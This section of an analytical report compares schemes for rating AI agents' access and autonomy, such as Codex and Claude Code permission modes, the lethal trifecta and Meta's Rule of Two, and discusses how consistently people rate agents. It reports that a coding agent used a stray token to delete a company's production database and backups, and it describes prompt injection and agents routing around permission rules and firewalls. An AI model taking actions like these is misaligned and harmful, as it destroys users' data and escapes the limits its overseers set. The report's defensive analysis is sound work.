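
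### Ladders

Operating systems have long had separate permissions to read a file, write to it and execute it as a program. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, uses similar distinctions for its sandbox, which limits what the agent's commands can do. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes three common modes, which form a ladder because each allows everything the previous one does. In read-only mode, the agent can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. In workspace-write mode, it can also edit files and run routine commands inside the project folder. The danger-full-access mode removes the limits on file and network access.

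Codex has a separate setting for when the agent must stop and ask. The agent can ask before any command outside a trusted set, ask only when it needs to leave the sandbox, or never ask. Three sandbox modes and three approval policies make nine combinations. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* recommends, among other combinations, an agent that can only read files and never asks for approval, which is close to the calculator agent. But the two settings aren't fully independent. If a read-only agent may ask for approval, it can edit a file once the user approves, so "read-only" is a firm limit only for an agent that can't ask.

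Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has six permission modes. Manual mode lets the agent read without a prompt, but nothing else. The acceptEdits mode also allows file edits and common file commands, auto mode has a second model review actions in place of the user, and bypassPermissions skips almost every check. Those four can be roughly ordered by how much the agent can do without asking the user. Plan mode is for exploring a project before changing it. The dontAsk mode runs only tools that someone approved in advance, so it can be very strict or very loose depending on the list.

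Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that the modes control whether the agent asks before an action, while the sandbox and other isolation control what the action can reach. The modes are therefore closer to autonomy levels than to the access tiers they resemble. Anthropic recommends bypassPermissions only inside isolated containers or virtual machines, where the agent may have nothing valuable to damage. Someone who recorded the mode as the agent's access level would rank that agent above one in acceptEdits mode on a programmer's laptop, although the agent on the laptop could probably do more harm.

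*The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, from the cloud provider AWS, has a similar problem. Like Feng, McDonald and Zhang, it separates agency, here what an agent can and may do, from autonomy, and notes that an agent can have a lot of one and little of the other. But its table gives each of its four "scopes" the same amount of both (none, limited, high or full), so the matrix works as a single scale.

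AWS illustrates the scopes with an agent that books meetings:

1. No agency: the agent finds free times, and a person sets up the meeting.
2. Prescribed agency: the agent suggests a time and sends the invitation after the user approves.
3. Supervised agency: the user asks for a meeting, and the agent books it without checking back.
4. Full agency: the agent notices in the summary of a video call that six people agreed to meet, and books the meeting without a request from anyone.

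The agent's access to the calendars hardly changes between scopes 2 and 3. In scope 3 it can add the same meeting to the same calendars, but it no longer needs approval. Other agents don't fit any single scope. The calculator agent belongs in scope 1 by what it can change, but close to scope 4 if it starts its own work. An agent that can alter every system in a company but needs approval for each change belongs in scope 4 by access and scope 2 by autonomy.

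This could lead a company to choose the wrong controls. In another post, AWS recommends fixed controls outside the agent on its tools, operations and data, and suggests using the matrix to decide how strict they should be based on the agent's autonomy. An agent that has access to everything but asks for approval before acting could then get light controls, and its safety would depend on how carefully someone reviews its requests. Huang (2025), in *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, soon proposed a version of the matrix with more than one dimension.

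### Checklists

Willison, a software developer, coined the term "prompt injection" for attacks that hide instructions in something an agent reads, such as an email or a web page. Language models can't reliably tell these instructions from their user's, so an agent may obey them. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three abilities that together let an attacker steal data this way: access to private data, exposure to content an attacker could control, and a way to communicate with the outside world.

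The trifecta is a checklist because an agent either has all three elements or it doesn't. It applies to the whole agent because tools that are harmless alone can together supply all three. A single tool can also supply them all. Willison's example is a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The connector could read public bug reports that anyone can write, read private projects, and publish proposed changes that contained the private material.

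Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the checklist into a design rule. In one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: [A] it processes untrustworthy inputs, [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and [C] it changes something or communicates externally. An agent that needs all three should run only under supervision, such as human approval.

Meta applies the rule to an email assistant that an attacker tries to control through a spam message. The developer can remove A by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, or remove B by running it in a test environment with no real data. Another option is to limit C by letting the assistant send new messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Each design leaves a different pair of abilities in place, so these combinations don't form a single ranking.

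In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed the rule because his trifecta covers only data theft, while property C includes other changes. He later added an objection to the post that Meta's diagram marked the combination of A and C as safe. An agent with no private data can still do harm if an attacker controls what it changes. For example, if an agent reads web pages and fills in forms, a hidden instruction could make it post spam.

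Both checklists help against attackers, but neither measures how much damage an agent could do by mistake. One of Meta's examples is an internal coding agent that can change live company systems with little human involvement. It satisfies the rule because it reads only trusted material, yet it could delete a database after misunderstanding an honest request. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not protect against agent mistakes or excessive privileges.

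The labels also omit some abilities. Meta labels a travel assistant [AB], although the assistant can make reservations and pay deposits once the user confirms. Someone who read that label as a statement of access would wrongly conclude that the agent can't spend money.

### A grid of authority

*The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) separates an agent's authority, or what it may do, from its autonomy. The matrix is a table for security teams with one row per workflow, and its autonomy column has a separate setting for each kind of action, such as reading, sending or deleting. In Zeltser's view, an agent that removes phishing emails can safely read every mailbox, but one wrong deletion could permanently destroy a legitimate message. A team could therefore let the agent read emails without approval but require approval for deletions.

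The other columns list who answers for the agent, where someone can approve or reverse an action, what harm remains possible, and which events reopen the decision. In a shorter version, Zeltser suggests that removing two legitimate messages in a quarter could be one such event, and that a significant change to the model should also trigger a review.

This is the most informative of the schemes, but it records what a team has decided to allow, which may differ from what the agent can do. Zeltser writes that software settings or manual checks must enforce each row. If the phishing agent's password also lets it delete mailboxes and nobody knows, the row won't show that.

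| Scheme | Form | What it mainly records | Would it separate a draft folder from a customer database? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex sandbox modes | Ladder | Where the agent can write and whether it can use the network | Only if one of them is outside the sandbox |
| Codex sandbox and approval settings | Grid | The same limits, and when the agent asks | Only if one of them is outside the sandbox |
| Claude Code permission modes | Rough ladder | When the agent asks | No |
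| AWS scopes | Ladder | Access and autonomy combined | No |
| Lethal trifecta | Checklist | Abilities that allow data theft | Yes, because the database holds private data |
| Rule of Two | Checklist with a limit | Abilities that make prompt injection dangerous | Yes, because the database is sensitive |
| Zeltser's matrix | Grid | Authority for each kind of action | Yes, if the row names the system |

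### Building an access record

An access record lists what one deployment can reach and do. Suppose an online shop uses a coding agent that works in one project folder, can open a short list of websites, and has a connector to the shop's customer complaints system. The agent's settings page might describe this access as "write access, project folder".

The first step is to list every tool and credential (password or key) that the agent could use. OpenAI warns that approving a familiar service does not mean approving every action it offers, so a single entry for "complaints system" is too vague. The list needs separate entries for searching complaints, changing them, emailing customers and administering the system. It should also include credentials that nobody meant to give the agent, such as a key in an old configuration file.

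A list of the tools a company deliberately gives an agent can omit the access that matters most, as an incident at PocketOS showed in April 2026. PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, its founder, Crane, describes how a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers depended on, and the backups stored with it. The agent had been doing a routine task in a test environment when it found a token, a kind of password for programs, in an unrelated file. Someone had created the token to manage web addresses, but it had blanket access, according to Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*.

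Next, the assessor marks what each tool or credential can read, what it can change and where it can send information. For the shop's agent, the result might look like this:

| Tool or credential | Can read | Can change or send | Can someone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| File tools | Project folder | Project folder | Yes, if the file's earlier version is saved |
| Complaints connector | All complaints, with names and addresses | Closes complaints and emails customers | Complaints can be reopened, but emails can't be recalled |
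| Command line | Everything the programmer's account can open | Everything that account can change | Depends on the file or system |
| Hosting key in an old file | Customer database | Deletes the database and its nightly backup | Only from a copy that the key can't delete |

The last column should be filled in as a separate step, because a yes or no is often too simple. PocketOS first had to fall back on a three-month-old backup. Railway, its hosting company, later restored the lost data from off-site backups, as Particle.news reported. The deletion was therefore reversible, but Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported a 30-hour outage. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), written for a Russian security site, describes a case in which an agent confused a live database with a test one and backups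 saved only part of the data.

A useful entry would give the age of the latest backup, how long a restore takes, and whether the agent's own credentials can destroy the backup. It would also treat disclosure as potentially permanent, which means that "read access" is not always the mildest tier. Reading a customer's address changes nothing in the database, but if the agent posts the address on a public page, restoring a backup will not make it private again.

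The final step is to compare the declared permissions with the access the agent actually has. Anthropic's documentation on permission rules gives examples of how the two can differ. A rule that forbids Claude Code to read a file blocks its file tools and the common commands it recognizes, but doesn't stop a script that the agent writes and runs from opening the file directly. Limiting the agent's web tool to approved sites doesn't prevent the agent from reaching other sites through the command line. Anthropic recommends a sandbox for limits that must hold whichever program the agent uses.

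An agent may also inherit access from a user or autonomy from another agent. If it runs under a programmer's account without a sandbox, it can generally open whatever the programmer can. When a Claude Code agent in auto, acceptEdits or bypassPermissions mode starts helper agents, they inherit that mode, according to Anthropic.

Other gaps appear when a tool changes. OpenAI notes that an update may add a write action to a connector that was read-only. Labels on tools can also be wrong. Codex always asks for approval when a connected tool's action is labelled destructive, so this safeguard depends on the tool's maker labelling actions correctly.

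An assessor can test for such gaps safely by putting a fake secret in a forbidden file and trying to read it through a script, then trying to reach an unlisted website from the command line. They could also query each service for the permissions the agent's key grants, without using the dangerous ones. Codex includes a command for running other programs inside its sandbox, so a tester can see what the sandbox blocks without involving the model.

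A successful attempt proves that the access exists, but a failed one rules out only the route tried, and a more capable agent may find another. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) writes that he was impressed by how well the latest models find ways through firewalls when they think a credible source has told them to. He wants to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. The record should therefore include everything a skilled person could reach from the agent's starting point, even if the current model has never tried to reach it.

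The agent's automatic safeguards may need the same information. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the model reviewing the agent's actions may allow a risky one if it lacks context about the user's environment. For example, emptying a test copy of a database is routine and emptying the live database is risky, but the command may be identical.

### Two agents with write access

Suppose the online shop also uses two agents that work without approval prompts. One edits newsletters in a draft folder, and the other updates orders in the production database. Both are listed in the shop's register as having "write access".

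| | Newsletter agent | Order agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tier | Write access | Write access |
| Can change | 40 drafts | Every order and delivery address |
| Worst effect before a person decides | All the drafts are lost or wrong | All the orders are lost or wrong |
| How to undo it | An editor restores earlier versions in minutes | An engineer restores the backup from 2 a.m. |

If the order agent deletes the database at 5 p.m., the backup will be 15 hours old. At 200 orders an hour, the shop will lose 3,000 orders even if the restoration works perfectly. If the newsletter agent makes an equally bad mistake, an editor will lose part of an afternoon.

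Any rule based on the tier will be wrong for one of the agents. If the shop requires approval for all write access, the editor has to approve harmless changes to drafts and may start approving them without reading. If it requires none, nobody checks changes to the orders.

The software vendor can reasonably reply that it can't know what its customers keep in their folders and databases. A tier such as "write access" accurately describes the setting the vendor controls and helps buyers compare products. The customer has to record what those folders and databases contain, which takes work, especially since employees may disagree about which systems are sensitive. Zeltser keeps the task manageable by listing only workflows where a mistake would be costly or hard to reverse. Under that rule, the shop would record the order agent first and could probably leave out the newsletter agent.

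The shop could also reduce the order agent's access without changing its tier. An engineer might give the agent a new password that lets it update only the delivery status of one order at a time, with the old value saved. The agent would still have write access, but it could no longer delete an order or change an address.

The newsletter agent could become more dangerous in the same way. If a colleague sets the website to publish everything in the draft folder each hour, the agent can then put text in front of every customer, even though its permissions haven't changed. The colleague may not know the agent exists, so the shop needs to review the record when connected systems change as well as when someone changes the agent.

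## Measuring whether raters agree

If a company rates its coding agent at level 3 and an outside auditor rates it at level 4, a rule for agents at level 4 and above applies only if the auditor's rating counts. An agreement study estimates how often raters would disagree in this way.

Software engineers worked out how to run such a study in the 1990s, during trials of SPICE, a method for assessing software processes that became the international standard ISO/IEC 15504. El Emam (1998), in *Benchmarking Kappa for Software Process Assessment Reliability Studies*, lists the instructions that the assessors followed. A version for agents could have five steps:

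1. Choose deployments from the whole range of the scale, including some that seem to fall between levels.
2. Put together one file of evidence for each deployment, with its settings, permissions, tools and instructions, and a log of its ordinary work.
3. Give the same file to at least two raters, who assign levels without talking to each other and write down their reasons.
4. Calculate how far the raters agree beyond what chance would produce.
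5. Bring the raters together to settle each case and find out why they differed.

The raters don't have to be leading experts. In the SPICE trials they needed only the minimum qualifications, because people with those qualifications would later do the real assessments. An agent study that uses the scale's designers as raters will probably find more agreement than a regulator's inspectors would reach.

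When raters share evidence, the study tests only their ratings and not their search for evidence. Both SPICE assessors sat in the same interviews. Separate interviews would have tested the whole assessment, but El Emam explains that they would have cost much more and that the staff might have learned the right answers from the first interview. This is less of a problem with agents, because reading a settings file doesn't change it. A validator can probably add a second round in which each rater collects the evidence alone.

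### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two raters judge whether each of 100 agents is at level 4 or above.

| | Rater B: yes | Rater B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: yes | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Rater A: no | 10 | 75 | 85 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

The raters agree on 80 agents, so their raw agreement is 80%. But each answers "no" 85% of the time, so they would often agree by chance. Both would say "yes" in 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% of cases and "no" in 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25%, so they would agree 74.5% of the time.

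Cohen's kappa compares the agreement beyond chance with the most that the raters could have achieved. If Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe) = (0.80 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.22.

The raters achieved only about a fifth of the possible agreement beyond chance. In the table's first row, rater A puts 15 agents at level 4 or above, and rater B agrees on 5 of them. A company that disliked its rating could therefore ask for a second opinion and escape the rule two times out of three.

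A low kappa doesn't necessarily mean that the raters are careless, because kappa also depends on how common each answer is. Suppose that each rater judges 90% of agents correctly, whatever their true level, and that the two raters' mistakes are independent. The same two people would produce very different results in two samples of 100 agents:

| | 5 agents are truly at level 4 or above | 50 agents are truly at level 4 or above |
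|---|---|---|
| Both raters say yes | 5 | 41 |
| Both raters say no | 77 | 41 |
| They split | 18 | 18 |
| Raw agreement | 82% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Chance that the second rater confirms a "yes" | 36% | 82% |

A kappa of 0.25 therefore arguably understates the raters' skill. But if highly autonomous agents were rare, companies would still get the results in the first column, because most "yes" ratings would be mistakes about ordinary agents.

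A sample with many agents at every level best shows whether raters can tell the levels apart, but its kappa will usually be higher than it would be in a population where most agents are at low levels. A validator should therefore report how many agents received each level and estimate how often a second rater would confirm a high rating in the population that the rule covers.

### Choosing a statistic and interpreting it

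Plain kappa counts a disagreement between levels 3 and 4 as heavily as one between levels 1 and 5. Weighted kappa penalizes smaller disagreements less. With quadratic weights, the penalty is the square of the distance between the two ratings, so it is 1 for a difference of one level, 4 for two levels and 16 for four.

The choice of weights can change kappa considerably. For *Beyond Training* (2026), two raters scored seven mechanisms for governing AI on a four-point scale. They agreed exactly on five and differed by one point on two. Those ratings give a kappa of 0.53 without weights, 0.63 with linear weights, where the penalty is the distance between the ratings, and 0.74 with quadratic weights. With one more exact agreement, the quadratic kappa would have been 0.87. The researchers committed to quadratic weights before they compared any ratings, so they couldn't pick the weights that gave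 the highest kappa.

Weighted kappa suits a scale that people use as a rough description. It is less suitable for a rule that starts at level 4, because only disagreements across that cut-off, such as between levels 3 and 4 rather than 1 and 2, affect whether the rule applies. For such a rule, the validator should also convert each rating to yes or no, according to whether it is level 4 or above, and calculate plain kappa, as in the first example.

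Cohen's kappa is for two raters. Fleiss' kappa covers three or more, and different raters can rate different agents. Krippendorff's alpha can also handle ordered levels and missing ratings, which is useful when some raters decide they have too little evidence to assign a level. None of these helps if every rater gives every agent the same level, because observed and expected agreement are then both 100%. As *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out, kappa is undefined in that case, not perfect. In the SPICE trials, El Emam had to leave out 4 of 75 assessed processes because all their ratings fell in one cell of the agreement table.

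Researchers often attach a verbal label to a kappa value, but these labels are only conventions. A kappa of 0.64 is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale, "good" on Altman's and "intermediate to good" on Fleiss's. Landis and Koch admitted that their boundaries were arbitrary.

El Emam tried to set a better standard by collecting kappas from 70 software processes that professional assessors had rated. A quarter were below 0.44, half were below 0.62 and a quarter were above 0.78. A kappa of 0.64 is therefore slightly above the median, but that doesn't make it good enough to decide who gets a contract. El Emam noted that nobody had a clear economic basis for setting such a threshold. For a regulator of AI agents, the chance that a second rater confirms a high rating is probably more useful than any of the labels.

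### Ten AutoGen applications

A second annotator checked the AI Agent Index's entries, but the check pooled autonomy with simple facts. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) measured agreement on autonomy itself. Three researchers scored ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for making agents. They read the orchestration code, which passes messages between the language models, the tools and the user, but didn't run the agents.

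They scored five attributes, each with a lower, middle and higher level of autonomy. Two of these, actions and environment, determine an agent's impact and are largely about access. The other three concern oversight, and human-in-the-loop is the closest to autonomy as Feng, McDonald and Zhang define it.

| Attribute | Lower level | Higher level | Applications at lower, middle, higher | Fleiss' kappa |
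|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration | Agents interact in a fixed order | Interaction has no set end | 2, 5, 3 | 0.67 |
| Human-in-the-loop | Agents always consult the user | Agents never consult the user | 2, 1, 7 | 0.65 |
| Environment | Limits on internet, memory and computing | Internet and the local machine | 1, 2, 7 | 0.60 |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs | 5, 5, 0 | 0.47 |
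| Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code | 0, 2, 8 | 0.30 |

The overall kappa was 0.64, which Cihon and colleagues took as a sign that the raters applied the criteria consistently. But the separate kappas for the five attributes average only 0.54. The overall kappa is probably higher because it pools the attributes. Most applications score high on actions and none do on observability, so raters who knew only this would agree fairly often across the whole table. The separate kappas correct for this agreement, so they better measure whether raters can tell one application from another.

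The two attributes with the highest kappas have fairly concrete rules. For human-in-the-loop, the raters looked up a setting that controls whether an agent asks for human input always, only about when to stop, or never. For orchestration, they looked for a limit on the number of rounds or automatic replies.

The main flag for actions was also a setting, which turns code execution on or off. A rater who checks only that setting will miss what developers can enable by adding their own tools or combining AutoGen with other frameworks. For environment, an application inside a closed container may still reach outside it by calling other systems. For observability, the raters could find the logs, but had trouble deciding whether logs that help a developer also give an ordinary user a meaningful view of what the agent is doing.

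Even the concrete rules left some room for judgment. Cihon and colleagues describe two applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, in which one sub-agent involves a human and the others don't. The scoring rules put such mixed settings at the middle level, but the consensus ratings put GraphRAG at the lower level and Dream Team at the higher one. The raters may have had a good reason, since the human can be the main source of input in one application and only a fallback in another, but a new rater couldn't have predicted these ratings from the rules. Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that seeks approval after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that seeks it after every mouse click, and suggest that the answer may depend on what the approval is for.

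The kappa for actions is low partly because of the sample. Eight of the ten applications were at the top level and none at the bottom, so raters would often agree by chance. If the individual ratings were spread roughly like the consensus ratings, two raters would agree on actions by chance about 68% of the time, and a kappa of 0.30 would mean that they actually agreed about 78% of the time. The same calculation for observability gives chance agreement of 50% and actual agreement of about 74%. The raters therefore seem to have agreed about equally often on the two attributes, although the kappa for actions is much lower.

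Skew can't be the whole explanation, however. The human-in-the-loop ratings were almost as lopsided, with seven applications at the top level, and agreement still reached 0.65. The observability ratings were evenly divided between two levels, but agreement was only 0.47.

Ten applications are too few to rank the attributes reliably. If one rater had changed one score for actions, the kappa for that attribute could have moved by 0.1 to 0.3, enough to bring it level with observability or close to zero. All ten applications also used the same framework, and five were among its most popular. Researchers studying commercial agents would need many more cases and could rarely inspect the agents' code. The raters also didn't assign an overall autonomy level, so the 0.64 doesn't show whether they would have agreed on one.

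Cihon and colleagues present the exercise as a pilot and acknowledge most of these limits. The pilot provides some evidence that people can rate an agent's approval settings consistently from its code, but much less evidence that they can do the same for what the agent can do.

### Why written preferences are easier to rate

Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) report a much higher figure in *You Shall Not Pass!*, which asked 448 professional developers at Microsoft where they did and didn't want AI in their work. They sorted the written answers into five levels. At level 1 the AI has no role, and at level 2 it only makes suggestions. At level 3 it produces work that takes effect once the developer approves it. At level 4 it decides and acts unless the developer objects, and at level 5 it works with almost no human involvement.

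Most developers wanted to keep the final say. About 74% of the answers were at level 3 or below, and the typical limit was level 3 for writing code but level 2 for design work and for tasks such as mentoring. To check the sorting, two researchers independently coded the answers of 67 randomly chosen participants, and their agreement, measured by quadratic-weighted kappa, was 0.94.

Raters may not agree so well on deployed agents. A rater who reads the answer "AI can write the tests, but I have to review them" has all the evidence in one sentence. The answer belongs at level 3 even if the developer approves everything without looking, because the rater is classifying what the developer wrote. Someone who rates the developer's actual agent has to find out whether the approval step is switched on, which actions it covers and whether an administrator has overridden it. If the level depends on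 how involved people actually are, the rater also needs to know whether anyone reads the approval requests.

Choudhuri and colleagues also had rules that settled most conflicts in advance. The coder applied a fixed list of tests in order, from refusal of all AI help up to full automation, and stopped at the first match. If a developer wanted AI to write code but insisted on approving it, the approval requirement limited the level the answer could get. Answers on a boundary could get a label such as "level 2 to 3", and about 8% did. The team finalized its lists of key phrases using the full set of answers, so the rules fitted this material particularly well, although one of the two researchers had no part in developing them. The team had already dropped 412 people whose answers had too little content to classify.

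The statistic behind the 0.94 also gives partial credit for near misses, whereas Cihon's team reported Fleiss' kappa, which normally gives none. The gap between 0.94 and 0.64 therefore reflects different statistics as well as different tasks.

Other studies also suggest that agreement is high when the evidence is short and complete. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), three people labelled 120 agent tools. They reached an alpha of 0.88 on what kind of action each tool performs, and a kappa of 0.89 on the sensitivity of its data and whether it reaches outside systems. But they saw only each tool's name, description and list of inputs, so if a description was out of date, they could all agree that a tool is read-only and be wrong.

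Experts agree less without such a document. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), 52 AI specialists rated how much human involvement various work tasks would need, with an alpha of only 0.51. At least two specialists rated each task, and the organizers added reviews to keep the ratings for a task close together, so agreement might have been lower without those reviews.

### Finding the cause of disagreements

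A single kappa can't show whether the raters, the rules or the evidence caused the disagreements. El Emam, Briand and Smith tried to separate these causes in *Assessor Agreement in Rating SPICE Processes* (1996), a study at a British aircraft company. One assessor from the company and one from outside attended the same interviews, then rated the same 15 software processes. They agreed perfectly on four, but six fell short of the researchers' minimum, a kappa reliably above 0.4.

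The six failures had different causes. For one process, the assessors agreed on 94% of the ratings, but nearly all of these fell in a single category, leaving little variation from which to calculate kappa. For three others, one assessor consistently rated lower than the other. In one of those cases, the stricter assessor was a senior manager at the company, and agreement was no better than chance. The last two showed no consistent bias, and El Emam and colleagues suspected that the definitions were unclear, the rating scale was confusing or the assessors had too little evidence.

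The same checks would work for agents. If a vendor's staff rate its agents one level lower than outside auditors do nearly every time, better definitions may not help much, and the regulator may have to stop accepting vendors' own ratings. If the two sides disagree but are equally likely to give the higher level, the rules probably need revising. The raters' written reasons can then show whether they missed a fact, interpreted a rule differently or found no rule for the case.

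El Emam and colleagues also tested whether the scale had too many categories. They merged neighbouring ratings, such as "largely adequate" and "fully adequate", and recalculated kappa. For five processes, agreement rose substantially when the four categories became two. A similar test on a scale for AI agents might show that raters can tell level 3 from level 5 but not from level 4. If so, the scale should perhaps have fewer levels.

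Merging categories doesn't always improve agreement. *The Reliability of ISO/IEC PDTR 15504 Assessments* (Simon, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) reports a study of a later version of the method at the drug company Sanofi, where two outside assessors rated 40 examples of software processes. The original four categories gave the best agreement in most cases. One kappa fell from 0.60 to 0 after a merger because almost every rating was then in the same category.

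This later study is also the best precedent for people who defend levels. Weighted kappa was between 0.60 and 0.86 for the five attributes the assessors rated, and 0.70 for the overall capability level. Both assessors had done several such assessments and used a detailed standard. Simon and colleagues cautioned that another pair might not do as well, but their result shows that trained people can apply a maturity scale with reasonable consistency. The flaw that Bollinger and McGowan complained about early on in the grading of contractors is therefore not inherent in such scales.

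Consistency is harder to achieve when many people use a scale in their daily work. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives security flaws in software a severity score from 0 to 10, and companies use it to decide what to fix first. For *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues asked 196 CVSS users to score common kinds of flaws. The users disagreed on several components of the score, even for some of the most widespread flaws. One of these components, "user interaction", records whether a person other than the attacker has to take part in the attack. This is a simpler question than how far a person is involved in an agent's work.

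Nine months later, 59 of the users scored the same flaws again, and 68% of them gave different severity ratings. An agent study could also ask raters to repeat some of their ratings after a few months, without seeing their earlier answers. If the same person often assigns a different level to an unchanged deployment, differences in training or opinion can't explain all of the disagreement between raters.

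Wunder and colleagues found that unclear CVSS components explained the errors better than the users' experience did. Training might have helped a little, since 30% of the users had never read the documentation. About 85% considered CVSS inconsistent, but 80% found it useful. Both views are reasonable if people use a score to start a discussion, but they would be harder to reconcile if a score of 7 automatically triggered a fine.

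### Language models as raters

Language models could rate thousands of deployments at little cost, and they sometimes agree closely with people. Choudhuri and colleagues had three models from different companies code the developers' answers and took the majority label. These labels agreed with the two human researchers at kappas of 0.95 and 0.92. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a model matched the human consensus 95.8% of the time on a tool's main action, but only 85.7% on the sensitivity of its data.

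Models seem to find autonomy harder to classify when the rules are looser. In *Whose Good, Whose Place?*, Nemkova, Indukuri and Charles (2026) had two models classify the systems in 177 research papers as advisory, decision-support, mixed or fully autonomous, using only the titles and abstracts. The models agreed on 68% of the papers, with a kappa of 0.56, or 0.73 when weighted to give partial credit for near misses. Kappa was higher for the type of agent (0.79) and its goal (0.74), even without that credit.

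One of the researchers also coded 50 of the papers, and agreed with the two models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, on autonomy at kappas of 0.51 and 0.60. That sample included many papers on which the models had disagreed about other questions, so the kappas may understate agreement across the whole collection. Nemkova and colleagues concluded that the papers are ambiguous about autonomy, which is plausible because an abstract seldom mentions approval settings. But with only one human coder, the study can't show whether people would have agreed with each other any better. Both models were also far behind the best available in 2026.

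Models can also agree because they make the same mistake. Two copies of one model may misread a setting in the same way, just as Claude overcounted human involvement in Anthropic's usage data. Using models from different companies reduces this risk somewhat, but a validator should still compare a sample of their ratings with careful human ratings.

The newest test of models as raters suggests that the choice of evidence can matter more than the choice of rater. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) presents a maturity model with eight levels for how well developers have engineered an agent, including limits on how long the agent can run and controls on consequential actions. It doesn't measure autonomy, but the rating task is similar to Cihon's. Three copies of a Claude model read part of the code and documentation of each of 30 public agents and rated 40 capabilities. Fixed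 rules then turned those ratings into a level.

When a second panel of three read the same files, 27 of the 30 levels matched (kappa 0.79). Agreement was easier to reach because the rules allowed no agent above level 2 without evidence from runs, and most agents were at level 1. Another panel rated 22 of the agents, in most cases from a different selection of files. Only 11 levels matched, and kappa was 0.09, about what chance would produce.

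The judges typically saw only 11 files from a project with more than 100, and a program chose those files largely by their names. If it left out the file that limits the agent's steps, the judges had to say they couldn't rate that capability, which could lower the agent's level. In a separate test on nine of the agents, putting files with safety-related names first changed 23 of 54 safety ratings, while giving the same files to a new panel changed only 6.

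The usual statistics partly hid this problem. Although the panels had different files, their ratings of individual capabilities had an alpha of 0.81. But alpha left out every capability that only one panel could rate, and those gaps caused the levels to change. Naik and colleagues found the instability because they also calculated agreement on the final level and on whether the judges could rate each item. A study of autonomy levels should do the same.

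They recommend including the code behind each essential safeguard in the judges' files, or letting the judges ask for more. Human raters need this too. For the coding agent, the evidence file should include any administrator settings that override the programmer's, along with a recent activity log. Otherwise, two raters who see only the programmer's settings page may agree on a level that is weeks out of date.

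## Testing whether the levels form an order

Raters can agree perfectly on categories that have no order. Two laboratories will nearly always give a patient the same blood type, for example, but blood types don't form a ranking. People read numbered autonomy levels as a ranking, so a validator has to test the order separately from agreement between raters.

On an ordinal scale, every step up must mean more of the same property. Suppose an agent takes over planning at level 3 and asks fewer questions at level 4. The designers would then have to show that both changes increase the same property. Otherwise, the levels are two different scales joined end to end.

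A rule that starts at level 4 depends on the levels being ordered, because it treats level 5 as at least as serious as level 4 and level 3 as less serious. The certificates in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* also depend on the order, since a maximum level requires a ranking. SAE's committee avoided assuming an order by describing its driving levels as names for categories.

### Averaging and combining levels

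Even if the order is real, averages of levels can mislead. An ordinal scale fixes only the order of its levels, so its designers could relabel levels 1, 2, 3 and 4 as 1, 8, 9 and 10 without changing anything they claim. Suppose team A runs two coding agents, at levels 1 and 4, and team B runs two at level 2. Team A's average is higher than team B's under the original labels (2.5 against 2) but lower under the new ones (5.5 against 8).

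| Labels | Team A's average | Team B's average | Team that looks more autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 2 | A |
| 1, 8, 9, 10 | 5.5 | 8 | B |

Neither set of labels is wrong. The second would suit a scale on which the step from level 1 to level 2 is much larger than the later steps. A manager who wants to use the averages therefore needs separate evidence about the size of the steps.

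Comparing the share of agents at or above each level is safer. All of team B's agents are at level 2 or above, but only half of team A's are. Half of team A's agents are at level 3 or above, and none of team B's are. Each team is ahead at one cut-off, so we can't tell from the order of the levels alone which has more autonomy overall. If one team had at least as large a share as the other at every cut-off, its average would be at least as high whatever numbers we assigned to the levels, as long as they kept the same order.

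People routinely average ordinal scores, for example in customer surveys. This is often harmless because the conclusion would be the same under any plausible spacing between the scores. An analyst can check this by repeating the calculation with several spacings.

Combining two ordinal ratings causes a further problem, which risk analysts know from the risk matrix, a grid that combines broad ratings of a hazard's likelihood and severity into an overall risk rating. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) describes these grids as so common that people use them without question, particularly when they have little data. In 2008 Anthony Cox showed that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

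A risk matrix performs worst when likely hazards tend to be mild and severe ones tend to be rare, as the blog Eight to Late (2009) explains. It can then rank hazards less accurately than random choice would. Suppose likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, and the matrix counts anything above 0.5 as high. A hazard with likelihood 0.65 and severity 0.10 gets a medium rating because one score is high. A hazard with likelihood 0.35 and severity 0.40 gets a low rating. But their expected losses are 0.065 and 0.14, so the hazard with the lower rating is more than twice as bad.

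A company that combines an autonomy level with an access tier could easily create this pattern. A careful company will require agents that can reach the payment system to get approval, and will let agents in a sandbox run freely. Autonomy will then fall as access rises, which is when a combined rating is least reliable.

### Ladders that hide a partial order

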